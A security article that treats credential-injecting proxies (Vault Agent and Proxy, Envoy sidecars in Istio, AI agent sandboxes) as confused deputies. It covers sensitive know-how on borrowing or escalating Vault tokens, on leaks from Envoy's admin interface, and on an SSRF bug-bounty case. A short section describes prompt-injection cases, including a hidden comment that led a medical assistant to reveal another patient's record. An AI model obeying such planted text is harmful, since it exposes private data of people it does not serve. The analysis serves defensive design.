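# Local credential-injecting proxies as confused deputies: Vault, Envoy and AI agent sandboxes

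## What is a credential-injecting proxy, and what is a confused deputy?

A credential-injecting proxy is a program that holds a secret, such as a password or an API key, and adds it to other programs' requests before forwarding them, so those programs never handle the secret. Engineers put such proxies in front of databases and web services, and now also between AI agents (language models that act through tools) and the services those agents call. If the proxy does not check who is calling, every process that can reach it can act with its authority. Security engineers call a program that can be misused this way a confused deputy.

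The quick-start guide to *Secretless Broker*, an open-source proxy from the security company CyberArk, uses the example of a PostgreSQL database that accepts connections on port 5432 and requires a password. A user who doesn't know the password tries to log in there, and the database refuses. The user then runs the same command on port 5454, where the proxy accepts requests. The proxy looks up the username and password, which the demo keeps in environment variables and a real deployment would more likely keep in a vault. It performs the database's login handshake itself, then copies data in both directions between the user and the database. The user gets a prompt and reads a row from a table of counties without having typed a password.

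That second command includes no proof of who typed it, so another user on the same machine, or a malicious script, would have got the same prompt. The guide also includes a benchmark configuration whose listener accepts connections on every network interface. That is fine for a test on one laptop, but on a server it would let any machine that can reach the port use the database login.

People build these proxies for two main reasons, both given in the *Secretless Broker* guide. The first is to prevent theft. A password inside an application can leak through source control, a phished developer or a bug that dumps environment variables, but an application that never had the password cannot leak it. The second is to make it easier to rotate credentials, which means replacing them regularly. Applications that hold an old password tend to crash or lock themselves out when it changes, whereas a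 proxy needs the new one in only one place. HashiCorp's *Why use Agent or Proxy?* adds that a proxy saves work. Every client of Vault, HashiCorp's server for storing secrets, must log in and then manage a token. A large company may not have the staff to write and maintain that code for every application, so Vault Proxy can log in for them. Envoy, a general-purpose network proxy, has a filter that adds credentials to outgoing web requests. For AI agents, Sail's *Credential injection* promises that code in a Sail sandbox can use an API "but can never read the key".

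### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy described it about eleven years later in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler its own permission, the "home files license", to write files in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL.

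One customer learned that name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Neither the customer nor the compiler had broken a rule. Customers could name any output file they liked, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct when it was written. By Hardy's account, it became wrong when the compiler got that permission, and somebody would have had to check every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem.

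Hardy considered several ways for the compiler to check the file name, but none helped much. It could refuse files outside the customer's own directory, but writing to other directories was useful. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some callers had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the code was written. It could refuse BILL, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The system's general rule for opening files had also grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

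According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its licence and the customer who ran it, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between the two, which would have protected the billing file. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting.

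Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass in one for the debugging file. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not pass in a capability for it. *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture on the paper, describes a modern Unix equivalent, in which a launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and hands the compiler the open file handle, which a process cannot obtain by guessing. In both versions, the system should judge the request by the authority passed with it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capability systems and ordinary access control differ fundamentally. They also gave the first formal definition of freedom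 from confused deputy attacks for programs in a programming language.

A local proxy has the same structure as Tymshare's set-up. The stored credential corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the URL or query in the request corresponds to the file name. Like a file name, a URL identifies a thing without showing that the sender has any right to it. The remote service then checks the credential and finds it valid. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, in which a product forwards a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself.

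The analogy is imperfect because Tymshare's compiler applied its licence to a customer's file by accident, while a credential-injecting proxy is designed to apply its credential to callers' requests. This design becomes a flaw when the caller is not one the operator intended to serve, or when an intended caller sends a request that somebody else composed.

### How an unintended request arrives

Operators often restrict access to the proxy by having it listen only on loopback (localhost), the network address that processes on one machine use to reach each other. This blocks direct connections from other machines but normally still allows them from every process on the same machine.

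Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, groups containers into pods. The containers in a pod share one network address and one loopback, so "the same machine" includes every container in the pod, and each can reach ports the others open on localhost. Red Hat's *Kubernetes network stack fundamentals* demonstrates this with a web server in one container and a set of basic tools in another. The second container fetched the server's page over localhost, although process isolation kept it from seeing the server's process ID.

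A sidecar is a helper container that runs in the same pod as the application it serves, typically for logging, monitoring or security. Kubernetes' *Sidecar Containers* specifies that sidecars always share the application's network. A Kubernetes overview (2025) uses the term "ambassador" for a helper that sends network requests on the application's behalf, and a credential-injecting proxy usually runs as one. Because the network is shared, a log shipper in the same pod can reach the proxy's port as easily as the application can.

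An attacker does not need to run code in the pod if the application has a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw. MITRE's *CWE-918* describes a web server that accepts a URL from outside and fetches it without adequately checking where the request will go. In MITRE's example, the code fetches any address the visitor supplies, including services on localhost. MITRE classifies SSRF as a special case of the confused deputy. With a local proxy behind the application, there are two deputies, because the application forwards the attacker's request over loopback to the proxy, which then adds its credential.

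Prompt injection is text that makes an AI agent reading it follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one sequence and enforces no boundary between them. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. In August, Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still put prompt injection first in its latest list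 for language-model applications.

The security firm Quarkslab disagrees with David C about where the fault lies, although both recommend fixed limits outside the model. Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's record by number. Logged in as patient 1, its researchers asked for patient 2's history and got it. A stricter instruction to the model blocked the direct request, but a hidden comment in an uploaded web page got around it. A check in the tool that compared the requested number with the logged-in user's stopped the attack. The model was a small one from 2024, so the experiment is weak evidence about how easily current models fall for such tricks, but the fix does not depend on the model. The fix required a login session to establish which patient was asking, and the *Secretless Broker* demo has no equivalent.

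### What a caller can reach

A short formula captures what is at stake. For a caller *c*:

reach(*c*) = P(*c*) ∪ (K ∩ A)

P(*c*) is everything the caller could do with its own permissions. K is everything the remote service allows someone holding the credential to do, and A is the set of requests the proxy's rules let through. A caller's reach is therefore P(*c*) plus whatever is in both K and A. Borrowed authority is the part of that overlap outside P(*c*), which is what the caller could not have done without the proxy.

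Suppose a database account may read and write every table, and the proxy passes only reads. K ∩ A is then "read every table", whichever caller *c* sends the request. A proxy that does not identify its callers applies the same A to all of them, so a log shipper with no database permissions can read every table, just as the application can. If the proxy can tell callers apart, A becomes A(*c*), which can be empty for the log shipper.

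The remote service can do little to make up for a proxy that cannot do this. HashiCorp warns that Vault cannot distinguish applications that share one proxy, and very strongly recommends a separate proxy for each. Envoy's *Credential injector* treats the inserted credential as the identity of the whole workload behind the proxy. The formula gives an upper limit, because an attacker using SSRF may control the URL but not the rest of the request, and so may get less than the full overlap.

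### Stealing a key and using it

Hiding a credential prevents copying, but it does not necessarily prevent misuse. Designers of SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, have long faced this problem. SSH users can run a helper program (called an "agent", though unrelated to AI) that holds their private keys and signs login requests for them. Miller writes in *RFC 9987*, the specification of the helper's protocol, that access to the helper is usually enough to have it perform operations with the keys. The main design aim is to stop an attacker with such access from copying the keys, but Miller concedes that this may not stop the attacker from "stealing use of those keys".

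OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction* describes how that typically happens. A user gives a remote machine access to the helper, and an attacker who controls that machine uses the keys to log in somewhere else. Users can make a key expire or require confirmation for each use, but according to OpenSSH they seldom do either.

Two cases from 2026 show the difference between stealing credentials from an AI proxy and using them through it. In March attackers compromised LiteLLM, a proxy that holds keys for dozens of AI providers, and harvested credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities, according to Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. Hartman, who is promoting a draft standard for credential brokers, presents this as a lesson about confused deputies, but it looks more like ordinary theft, which is a risk of keeping many keys in one proxy. The second case is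 a flaw in 9router, another proxy that stores provider credentials. Until version 0.5.2, a remote caller who had not logged in could send requests through the proxy and might use its stored credentials without seeing them, according to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*.

A thief with a copy of the key gets all of K, from anywhere, until somebody revokes the key, because the proxy's rules bind only requests that pass through the proxy. A caller who only uses the key through the proxy gets K ∩ A, and only while the listener is within reach. Narrow rules therefore meaningfully reduce what an attacker can do. If the proxy forwards everything, K ∩ A equals K, and hiding the key limits only where and for how long an attacker can act. The attacker can still do permanent damage in that time, such as deleting a table.

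If the injected credential permits reading other secrets or issuing new credentials, a caller can also steal those, because the proxy returns them in its reply. This matters most for a proxy in front of a secrets store such as Vault, where the reply to an ordinary request is often a password.

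## What does Vault's local proxy lend to a process that can reach it?

Vault answers few requests without a token, a string it issues when a client logs in. Each token carries policies, which list paths in Vault's API and what the holder may do at each one. According to HashiCorp's *Policies*, Vault refuses anything that no policy allows, so a token whose policies allow only reading `secret/foo` can do nothing else. Vault grants these rights to whoever sends the token. A local proxy that attaches its own token to other programs' requests therefore lends those programs everything the token's policies allow.

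HashiCorp ships this kind of proxy in two programs, Vault Agent and Vault Proxy. Vault Agent is older and also does other jobs, such as writing secrets into configuration files for applications to read. Vault Proxy mainly forwards requests. Both follow the same rules about whose token to use.

### From login to forwarded request

The proxy first logs in to Vault on its own, a feature HashiCorp calls auto-auth. The sample configuration in HashiCorp's *What is Vault Proxy?* uses an Amazon Web Services identity for this login. Vault issues an auto-auth token, which the proxy renews as needed.

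The operator also sets up one or more listeners, each either a TCP port or a Unix socket (a local connection point that appears as a file). A listener forwards requests to Vault unless the operator sets its role to `metrics_only`, which limits it to performance statistics. An operator who opens a port for a monitoring system without that setting also exposes the forwarding service.

A setting named `use_auto_auth_token` determines which token goes with a forwarded request. It has three values, and HashiCorp's *Use Vault Proxy as an API proxy* gives the rule for each:

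| `use_auto_auth_token` | Caller sends no token | Caller sends its own token |
|---|---|---|
| `false` (the default) | The request goes on without a token, and Vault refuses it in most cases | The caller's token wins |
| `true` | The proxy adds the auto-auth token | The caller's token wins |
| `"force"` | The proxy adds the auto-auth token | The auto-auth token wins, and the proxy discards the caller's |

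By default, the proxy lends nothing, because each caller needs its own token. Operators have to turn lending on, but many will, so that their applications don't have to log in.

With `true`, the caller chooses whose authority to use. A process with a weak token can send it and get its own rights, or omit it and get the proxy's. A hostile caller will pick whichever is more useful. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, had two authorities and no way to specify which one to use.

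`"force"` stops callers from using other tokens through the proxy, but it doesn't restrict who can use the proxy. A process with no rights of its own in Vault gets the auto-auth token's rights, just as it does under `true`. Under `"force"`, a program that deliberately sends a weaker token gets those rights too.

In HashiCorp's source code for version 1.14.5, the proxy's request handler logs the request's method and path. If the operator has chosen `"force"`, it deletes any token the caller sent. If the request then has no token and lending is on, it inserts the auto-auth token. It then forwards the request. The handler does not check which process sent the request or whether the application needs that path.

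The proxy's own rules let nearly everything through, so the caller's reach depends on the auto-auth token's policies. An operator can narrow this reach a little by confining all forwarded requests to one namespace (a separate partition of a Vault server) and the namespaces inside it.

Those policies can also grant more than they seem to. Vault ties permissions to the type of HTTP request rather than its effect, which HashiCorp warns is a common source of confusion. For example, a request for database credentials may cause Vault to create a new set, but the request is an ordinary GET and needs only "read" permission. An attacker exploiting an SSRF flaw limited to GET requests could therefore create a working database login, unless the operator requires a special request header.

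### HashiCorp's two example configurations

HashiCorp's example forwarding set-ups for Vault Agent and Vault Proxy both use `"force"`. The Vault Agent example, in *Use Vault Agent as an API proxy*, listens on TCP port 8100 at the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, without TLS. The Vault Proxy example listens on a Unix socket at `/var/run/vault-proxy.sock`, and HashiCorp describes this example as suiting a proxy "dedicated to a single application".

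Access to a Unix socket is easier to restrict than access to a loopback port, because file permissions apply to the socket. But the example sets no permissions and doesn't identify the application, so the proxy would also serve a second application that connected to it. "Dedicated" therefore describes how the operator should use the proxy.

Turning on TLS for the TCP port would not help much either. In its usual form, TLS encrypts the connection and proves the server's identity to the client, but it does not prove the client's identity, which is the proof needed here. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Vault Agent*, a user asked how to accept only local requests while keeping TLS. One reply said that TLS on loopback makes no sense, because an intruder on the machine can call the agent and has no reason to eavesdrop.

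The longer sample in HashiCorp's *What is Vault Proxy?* listens on both a Unix socket and TCP port 8100 on loopback. The `use_auto_auth_token` setting is at the top level of the file and applies to both listeners. If an operator copied this sample and restricted access to the socket file, a process without permission to open the socket could still connect to the port and get the same token's authority. HashiCorp calls the sample's values "very contrived", so it probably did not intend anyone to deploy them unchanged.

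### An illustrative example with four services

Suppose a company runs four services on one machine: orders, billing, email and search. Each needs three secrets from Vault and no two need the same one, so there are 12 in total. None of the services has a Vault token. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

The company first runs one Vault Proxy for all four services, with a token that can read all 12 secrets. Each service can now read nine secrets it doesn't need, so of the 48 pairings of a service with a secret it can read, 36 are unnecessary. If an attacker takes over the search service, the company has to replace all 12 secrets, including billing's.

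The company then gives each service its own proxy. Each proxy logs in under a separate Vault role, and its token grants read access to only that service's three secrets. If each service can reach only its own proxy, the 36 unnecessary pairings disappear, and an attacker in the search service can read only that service's secrets.

That result holds only if the proxies have different policies and the services can't reach each other's listeners. If the company copies one configuration file four times, all four proxies log in under the same role and every token can still read all 12 secrets. If the four proxies listen on four loopback ports of the same machine, the search service can call each port in turn and collect three secrets from each.

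| Arrangement | Secrets each service can read | Unnecessary pairings |
|---|---|---|
| One shared proxy | 12 | 36 |
| Four proxies with the same role | 12 | 36 |
| Four proxies with separate roles, all ports open to all services | 12 | 36 |
| Four proxies with separate roles, each open only to its own service | 3 | 0 |

If *n* services need *k* secrets each, a shared proxy creates *n*(*n* − 1)*k* unnecessary pairings of service and secret. With three secrets each, four services produce 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 such pairings, and 40 services produce 40 × 39 × 3 = 4,680. Each of the 40 services could read 120 secrets but would need only three. This is some reason to follow HashiCorp's advice to run a separate proxy for each application, but the advice is incomplete unless the roles and listeners are separate too.

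Even the best arrangement in the table protects the services only from each other, not from a log shipper that can reach one of their listeners.

### Can a caller keep what it borrows?

A stored password that a caller reads through the proxy stays valid until somebody changes it, but Vault revokes credentials it generated on request when it revokes the token that requested them. A Vault token would be more useful to a caller than either, because the caller could use it to talk to Vault directly.

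The simplest way to try to get the token is to send a request to `auth/token/lookup-self`. According to HashiCorp's *Token auth method (API)*, this endpoint returns a description of the token used to make the request, including the token itself in the `id` field. Vault's built-in default policy allows this request, and Vault attaches that policy to every token unless an operator opts out.

The proxy blocks this attempt. Its code in version 1.14.5 checks for `lookup`, `lookup-self`, `renew` and `renew-self` requests. If one of them concerns the auto-auth token, the proxy deletes the token and its accessor from the reply. An accessor is a reference that administrators can use to revoke a token without having the token itself. HashiCorp's engineers evidently wanted callers to use the auto-auth token without being able to obtain it.

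Token creation is not among the four requests. If a caller sends a request to `auth/token/create`, the proxy attaches the auto-auth token as usual. If that token's policies allow it, Vault replies with a new token, and the 1.14.5 code passes the reply to the caller unaltered. By default the new token has all the policies of the auto-auth token, as HashiCorp's *token create* confirms for tokens in the same namespace. The caller can then use the new token without the proxy.

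HashiCorp's *Token authentication* describes each new token as a child of the token that requested it, so revoking the auto-auth token also revokes any tokens created with it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and caching can prolong it. A caching proxy stores replies that contain newly created tokens and renews those tokens automatically, so it could renew one that an intruder created.

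A few permissions make the outcome worse:

- A token with the "sudo" capability on `auth/token/create` can request policies that it does not have itself.
- Administrators can define token roles, which are templates for new tokens. A role's list of allowed policies replaces the usual rule that a child can have only its parent's policies, so a caller with access to a generous role could leave with more authority than the proxy had.
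- A role can also produce "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so survive when Vault revokes the auto-auth token. A separate path, `auth/token/create-orphan`, does the same.

In an older version of Vault's source code, the default policy lets a token look up, renew and revoke itself, but has no rule for creating tokens. Vault denies any request that no policy allows, so a caller can get a lasting Vault token this way only if an operator has given the auto-auth token permission to create tokens. A broad rule, such as one covering everything under `auth/`, could grant that permission.

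The most reliable prevention is not to grant the permission. An operator who needs a broad rule can add a narrower one that denies `auth/token/create*`, where the asterisk also covers the orphan and role versions. Vault applies the most specific matching rule, so this denial overrides a general grant for `auth/*`, but an even more specific grant would override the denial. Denials have also had bugs. According to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026), version 2.1.2 in October fixed an inconsistency that could let requests bypass denials, and version 2.2.2 in November made denials case-insensitive.

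Vault also doesn't allow a token with a limited number of uses to create child tokens. A use limit would work as a safeguard for a short job, but a proxy that forwards requests all day would soon use up its token.

These precautions don't help if the caller can read the auto-auth token from disk. The sample configuration writes a copy to `/tmp/file-foo` for programs that use the token directly. The forwarding code reads its copy from memory, so an operator whose applications all go through the listener may not need the file.

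### What else the default policy lets a caller do

An unintended caller may not know which secrets exist, but the default policy, at least in that older version, helps it find out. One rule lets a token retrieve a combined list of the paths and permissions in all its policies. Vault's web interface uses this list to decide what to show, but a caller could also request it through the proxy and then try each path. The proxy's filter also leaves most of the `lookup-self` reply in place, including the token's expiry time and the names of its policies.

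Another rule gives each token a private storage area, called its cubbyhole. With a shared proxy, the four services in the example would all use one token and therefore one cubbyhole. The search service could read or delete anything that billing stored there.

Any process that can reach a listener with the `/proxy/v1/quit` endpoint enabled can also shut Vault Proxy down for everyone, because the endpoint requires no authorisation. HashiCorp leaves it off by default, lets operators enable it for individual listeners, and recommends doing so only on trusted interfaces. Vault Agent has an equivalent endpoint.

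A caller can still cause disruption when the quit endpoint is off, because the default policy also lets a token revoke itself. The caller can send a `revoke-self` request through the proxy, and nothing in the 1.14.5 handler stops it. Vault then revokes the auto-auth token, its children and every temporary database login the proxy obtained with that token. In the shared arrangement, one misbehaving service could cut off the other three. This seems a more serious risk than the quit endpoint, since it needs no optional feature other than token lending.

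Operators can edit the default policy, and Vault does not overwrite their changes. For tokens that serve a proxy, they could remove the ability to revoke themselves and list their own permissions. Removing self-renewal would probably be a mistake, because auto-auth has to keep its token alive.

### What the logs show

If somebody misuses the proxy, investigators will want to know which process did it. Vault can log nearly every request and reply, but HashiCorp's *Audit logging* notes that auditing is off in a new cluster. Once an operator turns it on, Vault rejects any request that it cannot record in at least one audit log.

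The audit log is detailed, but it identifies the token. HashiCorp's *Audit log entry schema* lists the log's fields, which include the time, the path, a hashed copy of the token, the token's display name and policies, and the network address the request came from. HashiCorp warns that this is the address "as seen by Vault" and that a proxy may mask the true client's address.

If the search service in the shared arrangement reads billing's payment key, Vault's audit log entry will show the shared token, its usual policies, the proxy's address and a permitted request for the key. Those fields would be the same if the billing service had made the request. Vault can also record request headers, such as the one giving the program's name and version, but the caller writes that header and can copy another program's.

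The proxy's own log has the same gap. When a request arrives, the 1.14.5 handler logs the method and path but nothing about the sender. To identify the sender, an investigator would have to match the time of the request against other records from the machine, if any exist.

The settings affect how well Vault's log identifies callers. With `true`, a caller that sends its own token appears in the log under that token. With `"force"`, the proxy discards the caller's token and the log shows only the auto-auth token, so the operator can't identify even callers that sent their own. Running a separate proxy for each service helps, because each service's requests then appear under a different token. If the search service's proxy requests the payment key, Vault denies the request and logs which token was used. Investigators still can't tell whether the request came from the search service or from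 another process using the same listener.

Caching can make the record even less clear. HashiCorp engineer Nayak explains in *Client side response caching using Vault Agent* that when a client asks for new credentials, Vault Agent can return a cached set that is still valid instead of asking Vault again. This protects Vault from badly configured clients that request credentials constantly. But an intruder may also receive the same database login that the application is using. The database's log would then attribute the intruder's and the application's queries to one account, and Vault would have no new request to record.

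### A deprecation without a stated security reason

HashiCorp has been planning to drop request forwarding from Vault Agent for more than three years. Its *Deprecation notices* lists June 2023 as the announcement date, April 2024 as the end of support and the second quarter of 2026 as the expected removal. That is considerably later than the schedule in HashiCorp's earlier *Feature deprecation notice and plans*, which put the announcement in version 1.14 and the removal in version 1.17.

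The second quarter of 2026 has passed, and HashiCorp does not appear to have removed the feature. Version 2.0 came out in April 2026. The removal is not in *Important changes*, HashiCorp's list of breaking changes in the 2.x series, last updated on 20 November, or in the release notes for versions 2.0.1 to 2.2.2. The notes for version 2.2.2, from 11 November, describe a change in how browsers display web pages that arrive "through Vault Agent or Vault Proxy", which suggests that Vault Agent still forwards replies.

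HashiCorp's documentation is inconsistent about whether the feature still works. The deprecation notices list it as "pending removal", which HashiCorp defines as a phase in which features fail and log errors. However, HashiCorp's comparison of the two programs marks the feature as "Deprecated", and a banner on the page about Vault Agent's forwarding states that deprecated features still work. The release notes suggest that it still works, but an operator who depends on it should test it before upgrading.

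On the Vault Agent page, HashiCorp recommends switching to Vault Proxy because it can cache static secrets, which reduces the number of requests to Vault. Vault Agent cannot do this when forwarding. In its deprecation notices, HashiCorp recommends Vault Proxy to anyone who needs forwarding, but does not say that it is retiring the feature because any local process could borrow the token.

Switching from Vault Agent to Vault Proxy does not fix the problem, because Vault Proxy has the same three settings with the same effects. An operator who moves a Vault Agent configuration across, including port 8100, will lend the same authority to the same processes. HashiCorp now also distributes both programs without the server in Vault Client, an Enterprise package that became generally available in version 2.2.2.

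An operator can avoid the listener by using Vault Agent's other features, which HashiCorp is keeping. Vault Agent can write secrets into files from a template, or start an application with the secrets in its environment variables. Neither method needs an open port, but the application then holds the actual secrets, which a credential-injecting proxy is meant to prevent.

OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, has kept the same design. According to its version 2.6 documentation, its proxy has the same three settings and the same rules about which token takes precedence. For the older agent program, OpenBao warns only that it will deprecate forwarding "in a future release". Its example for the newer proxy sets `"force"` and listens on TCP port 8100 at 127.0.0.1 without TLS, whereas HashiCorp's uses a Unix socket.

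## What do Envoy's local ports give to the application beside them?

Istio, an open-source service mesh, manages traffic between services in a Kubernetes cluster. It places an Envoy proxy in each pod as a sidecar and issues that proxy a certificate naming the workload, so applications need no encryption or login code of their own. Applications can use the proxy's identity by default, whereas Vault's proxy adds its token to their requests only if the operator enables this.

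Every container in the pod can reach two Envoy ports that give callers authority. The outbound listener sends the pod's requests to other services using the workload's certificate. The admin interface, on port 15000 by default, lets callers inspect and control Envoy.

### Borrowing the pod's identity

Suppose an orders pod holds the orders application, a log shipper and an Envoy sidecar, and the billing service accepts requests only from orders. The log shipper opens an unencrypted connection to billing, and firewall rules inside the pod redirect it to Envoy's outbound listener. Envoy then opens an encrypted connection to the sidecar in billing's pod using mutual TLS, in which each proxy presents its certificate to the other. Billing's sidecar finds that the certificate belongs to orders and lets the request through, so the log shipper has acted as orders without holding the certificate's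 private key.

A program has to connect to the right port to use Vault's proxy. In an Istio pod, firewall rules redirect the program's traffic to Envoy, so it uses the pod's identity even if its developers had never heard of Istio.

The rules barely distinguish between processes. They exempt one user ID, 1337, which Envoy itself runs under, according to *Istio Security Assessment* (Manning, Dileo and colleagues, 2020), an audit by the security firm NCC Group. A process with any other user ID gets the workload's identity on its outgoing TCP connections. A process that switches to 1337 bypasses Envoy and loses the identity. It may still reach other services, though, because sidecars accept unencrypted connections by default, according to Istio's *Security Best Practices*.

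In the formula from the first section, K is everything that other services let the orders service do, and A is whatever Envoy forwards. A is wide because Istio's authorisation policies control incoming traffic, not outgoing traffic. Another setting blocks requests to services Istio doesn't know about, but Istio's documentation describes it as best-effort and warns against relying on it for security.

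Operators therefore have to reduce K through the policies of the services that receive the requests. If billing let orders create invoices but not read customer records, the log shipper could still create false invoices but couldn't read the records. Policies that refuse particular URL paths can be bypassed. In one of Istio's examples, a policy refuses `/data/secret` but lets `/data//secret` through, because Istio's default settings don't merge the double slash. The application treats the two paths as the same. A policy that lists only the permitted paths is safer, because the sidecar refuses any spelling that isn't on the list.

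Kubernetes' own firewall, NetworkPolicy, can't separate the log shipper from the application either. *Security Risks for Sidecar Containers in Kubernetes* (Halinen, 2023), a master's thesis at Aalto University, explains that NetworkPolicy works on whole pods. A pod's containers share one address, so the firewall can't distinguish their requests, and it doesn't cover loopback traffic. The containers also share a service account, which is the pod's identity within Kubernetes, and each receives the account's token by default.

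Halinen's attacker is a compromised sidecar, such as a vulnerable third-party image or a malicious one installed by mistake. The NCC auditors were mostly concerned with the reverse case, an application that attacks its sidecar. The two cases are equivalent for local listeners.

Halinen built two prototypes that isolated a web server from a metrics sidecar on a small test cluster. One added firewall rules inside the pod, and the other moved the sidecar into its own pod and recreated the shared loopback between the two. Both worked, but Halinen thought their complexity might outweigh the benefit, and pointed to meshes that don't use sidecars, including Istio's ambient mode. Ambient mode takes the proxy out of the pod but still gives the whole pod one identity, so it wouldn't stop the log shipper from acting as orders.

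### What the admin interface controls

The admin interface lends a different kind of authority. A caller there gets control of the proxy instead of access to other services. Envoy warns that the interface has no authentication and that it is essential to limit access. The functions listed in Envoy's *Administration interface* fall into three groups:

| Effect | What a caller can do | Request type |
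|---|---|---|
| Reading | Get the full configuration, the addresses of other services, details of certificates, traffic statistics and start-up options | GET |
| Changing | Alter runtime settings and logging levels, reset counters, switch profilers on or off, make health checks fail | POST |
| Stopping | Make Envoy stop accepting connections, or make it exit | POST |

Envoy's admin interface returns an error if a GET request tries to change something. An attacker whose SSRF flaw can only send GET requests can therefore read from the interface but can't use it to change or stop anything. Vault offers less protection here, since an ordinary GET can create a database login.

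When Envoy exits, the firewall rules keep redirecting the pod's traffic to ports where nothing is listening, so the pod loses most of its network access. Kubernetes would normally restart the container. Telling Envoy to stop accepting connections could cause a longer outage, because the process can keep running while rejecting any new or changed listeners for traffic in the affected direction.

Envoy's documentation recommends putting a firewall around the admin interface or, "optimally", allowing access only through localhost. This is sensible when Envoy has a machine to itself. Istio restricts the interface to localhost, but containers in a pod share localhost, so the ones most likely to misuse the interface can still reach it.

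### Secrets in a configuration dump

The most revealing of the reading functions is `config_dump`, which returns the configuration Envoy is currently using. Envoy first tries to remove private keys and passwords from any TLS certificates in it. According to Envoy's documentation, this works properly only if the operator used the newer `typed_config` fields. In the older `config` fields, Envoy may miss a secret and return it.

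For a credential-injecting proxy, the bigger limitation is that this warning covers only certificates. Envoy's reference page for the dump's format likewise describes redaction "for private keys and passwords in TLS certificates". If an operator writes an API key directly into a rule that adds a header to outgoing requests, that key isn't part of a certificate, so the operator should assume that anyone who can read the dump can read the key.

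Something like this may have happened in Plano, a proxy for AI applications. According to CraftedSignal, a threat-news feed, outsiders could take API keys for language-model providers through the exposed Envoy admin interface in versions up to 0.4.37 without logging in. CraftedSignal's summary doesn't explain how the keys got out, so the case is only suggestive. Certificates are not always safe either. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49445* (2026) lists exposed TLS secrets among the possible effects of an open Envoy admin socket in Cilium, a Kubernetes networking product.

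### What the NCC auditors found

Google hired NCC Group to assess Istio in the summer of 2020. Four consultants spent 50 person-days on version 1.6.5. They examined how Istio configures Envoy, but not Envoy itself. They reported 18 findings and rated four high, five medium, seven low and two informational.

Finding 018, rated low, is that containers in a pod can reach the sidecar's admin interface. The auditors sent a single request from an application container and got back the proxy's configuration, including everything Envoy had received while running except the certificates' private keys. A caller could also shut Envoy down. The auditors noted that the interface offers few directly dangerous functions. The one for intercepting traffic, for example, needs an extension that Istio doesn't load by default.

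Manning and colleagues recommended turning the interface off by default. If Istio's central control software needed it, they suggested moving it to a Unix socket and adding a listener that would authenticate each request before passing it on. They also suggested setting `proxyAdminPort`, which chooses the interface's port, to 0 in a hardened configuration if that proved effective. They evidently hadn't tested this. According to Envoy's documentation on listeners, the operating system picks a port when the value is 0, so the setting could move the interface to an unpredictable port instead of closing it.

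Finding 022, rated informational, is that the boundary between the application and its sidecar is weak. The auditors gave four reasons:

- Anyone allowed to deploy a pod can add annotations that replace the sidecar's image or configuration. The auditors used this to install a configuration that ran any command they sent to the proxy.
- Istio built Envoy's configuration from a text template without properly escaping the values, so a deployer might be able to insert settings of their own.
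- A container can shut Envoy down through the admin interface, listen on the ports it leaves free and pose as the proxy.
- A container can contact Istio's control software directly and obtain the workload's certificate, because Istio had no strong way to ensure that only the sidecar could do so.

The last of these lets a container get its own certificate and act as the orders service without going through Envoy. The auditors recommended giving each sidecar a secret that it would have to present before Istio issued a certificate. They conceded that this would be difficult, because Kubernetes has no straightforward way to put a secret in a pod and hide it from people allowed to deploy that pod. They suggested adding custom checks on new pods or, failing that, having Istio publish guidance on hardening the boundary.

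### An SSRF attack on port 15000

The auditors warned that an attacker could reach the admin interface through an SSRF flaw. *SSRF to Envoy Admin Page* describes a case where this happened on an unnamed website. The security researcher sheepwall found the flaw and reported it through a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such reports.

The site let users add photos. When a user saved one, the browser sent the image's address to the server and got back a short code. When the browser later requested the image with that code, the server fetched whatever was at the address. sheepwall first replaced the image's address with that of a website that records incoming requests. The request that arrived there carried headers that the Envoy sidecar had added, which revealed the service's internal name, details of the cluster and some IP addresses.

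Those headers showed that the site used Envoy. sheepwall then submitted the localhost address of port 15000, and the server fetched Envoy's admin page. The company accepted the report as high severity.

sheepwall's claim to have been able to read the interface is well supported. The report also claims that an attacker could have changed runtime settings or shut the server down by submitting other links, and this is doubtful. Servers normally fetch images with GET, and Envoy requires POST for both actions. The claim could still be true if the server used POST or ran a very old version of Envoy, but the report doesn't describe an actual shutdown. The denial-of-service attack in finding 018 has the same requirement, so it would work only with an SSRF flaw that lets the attacker send a POST.

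### Was "low" the right rating?

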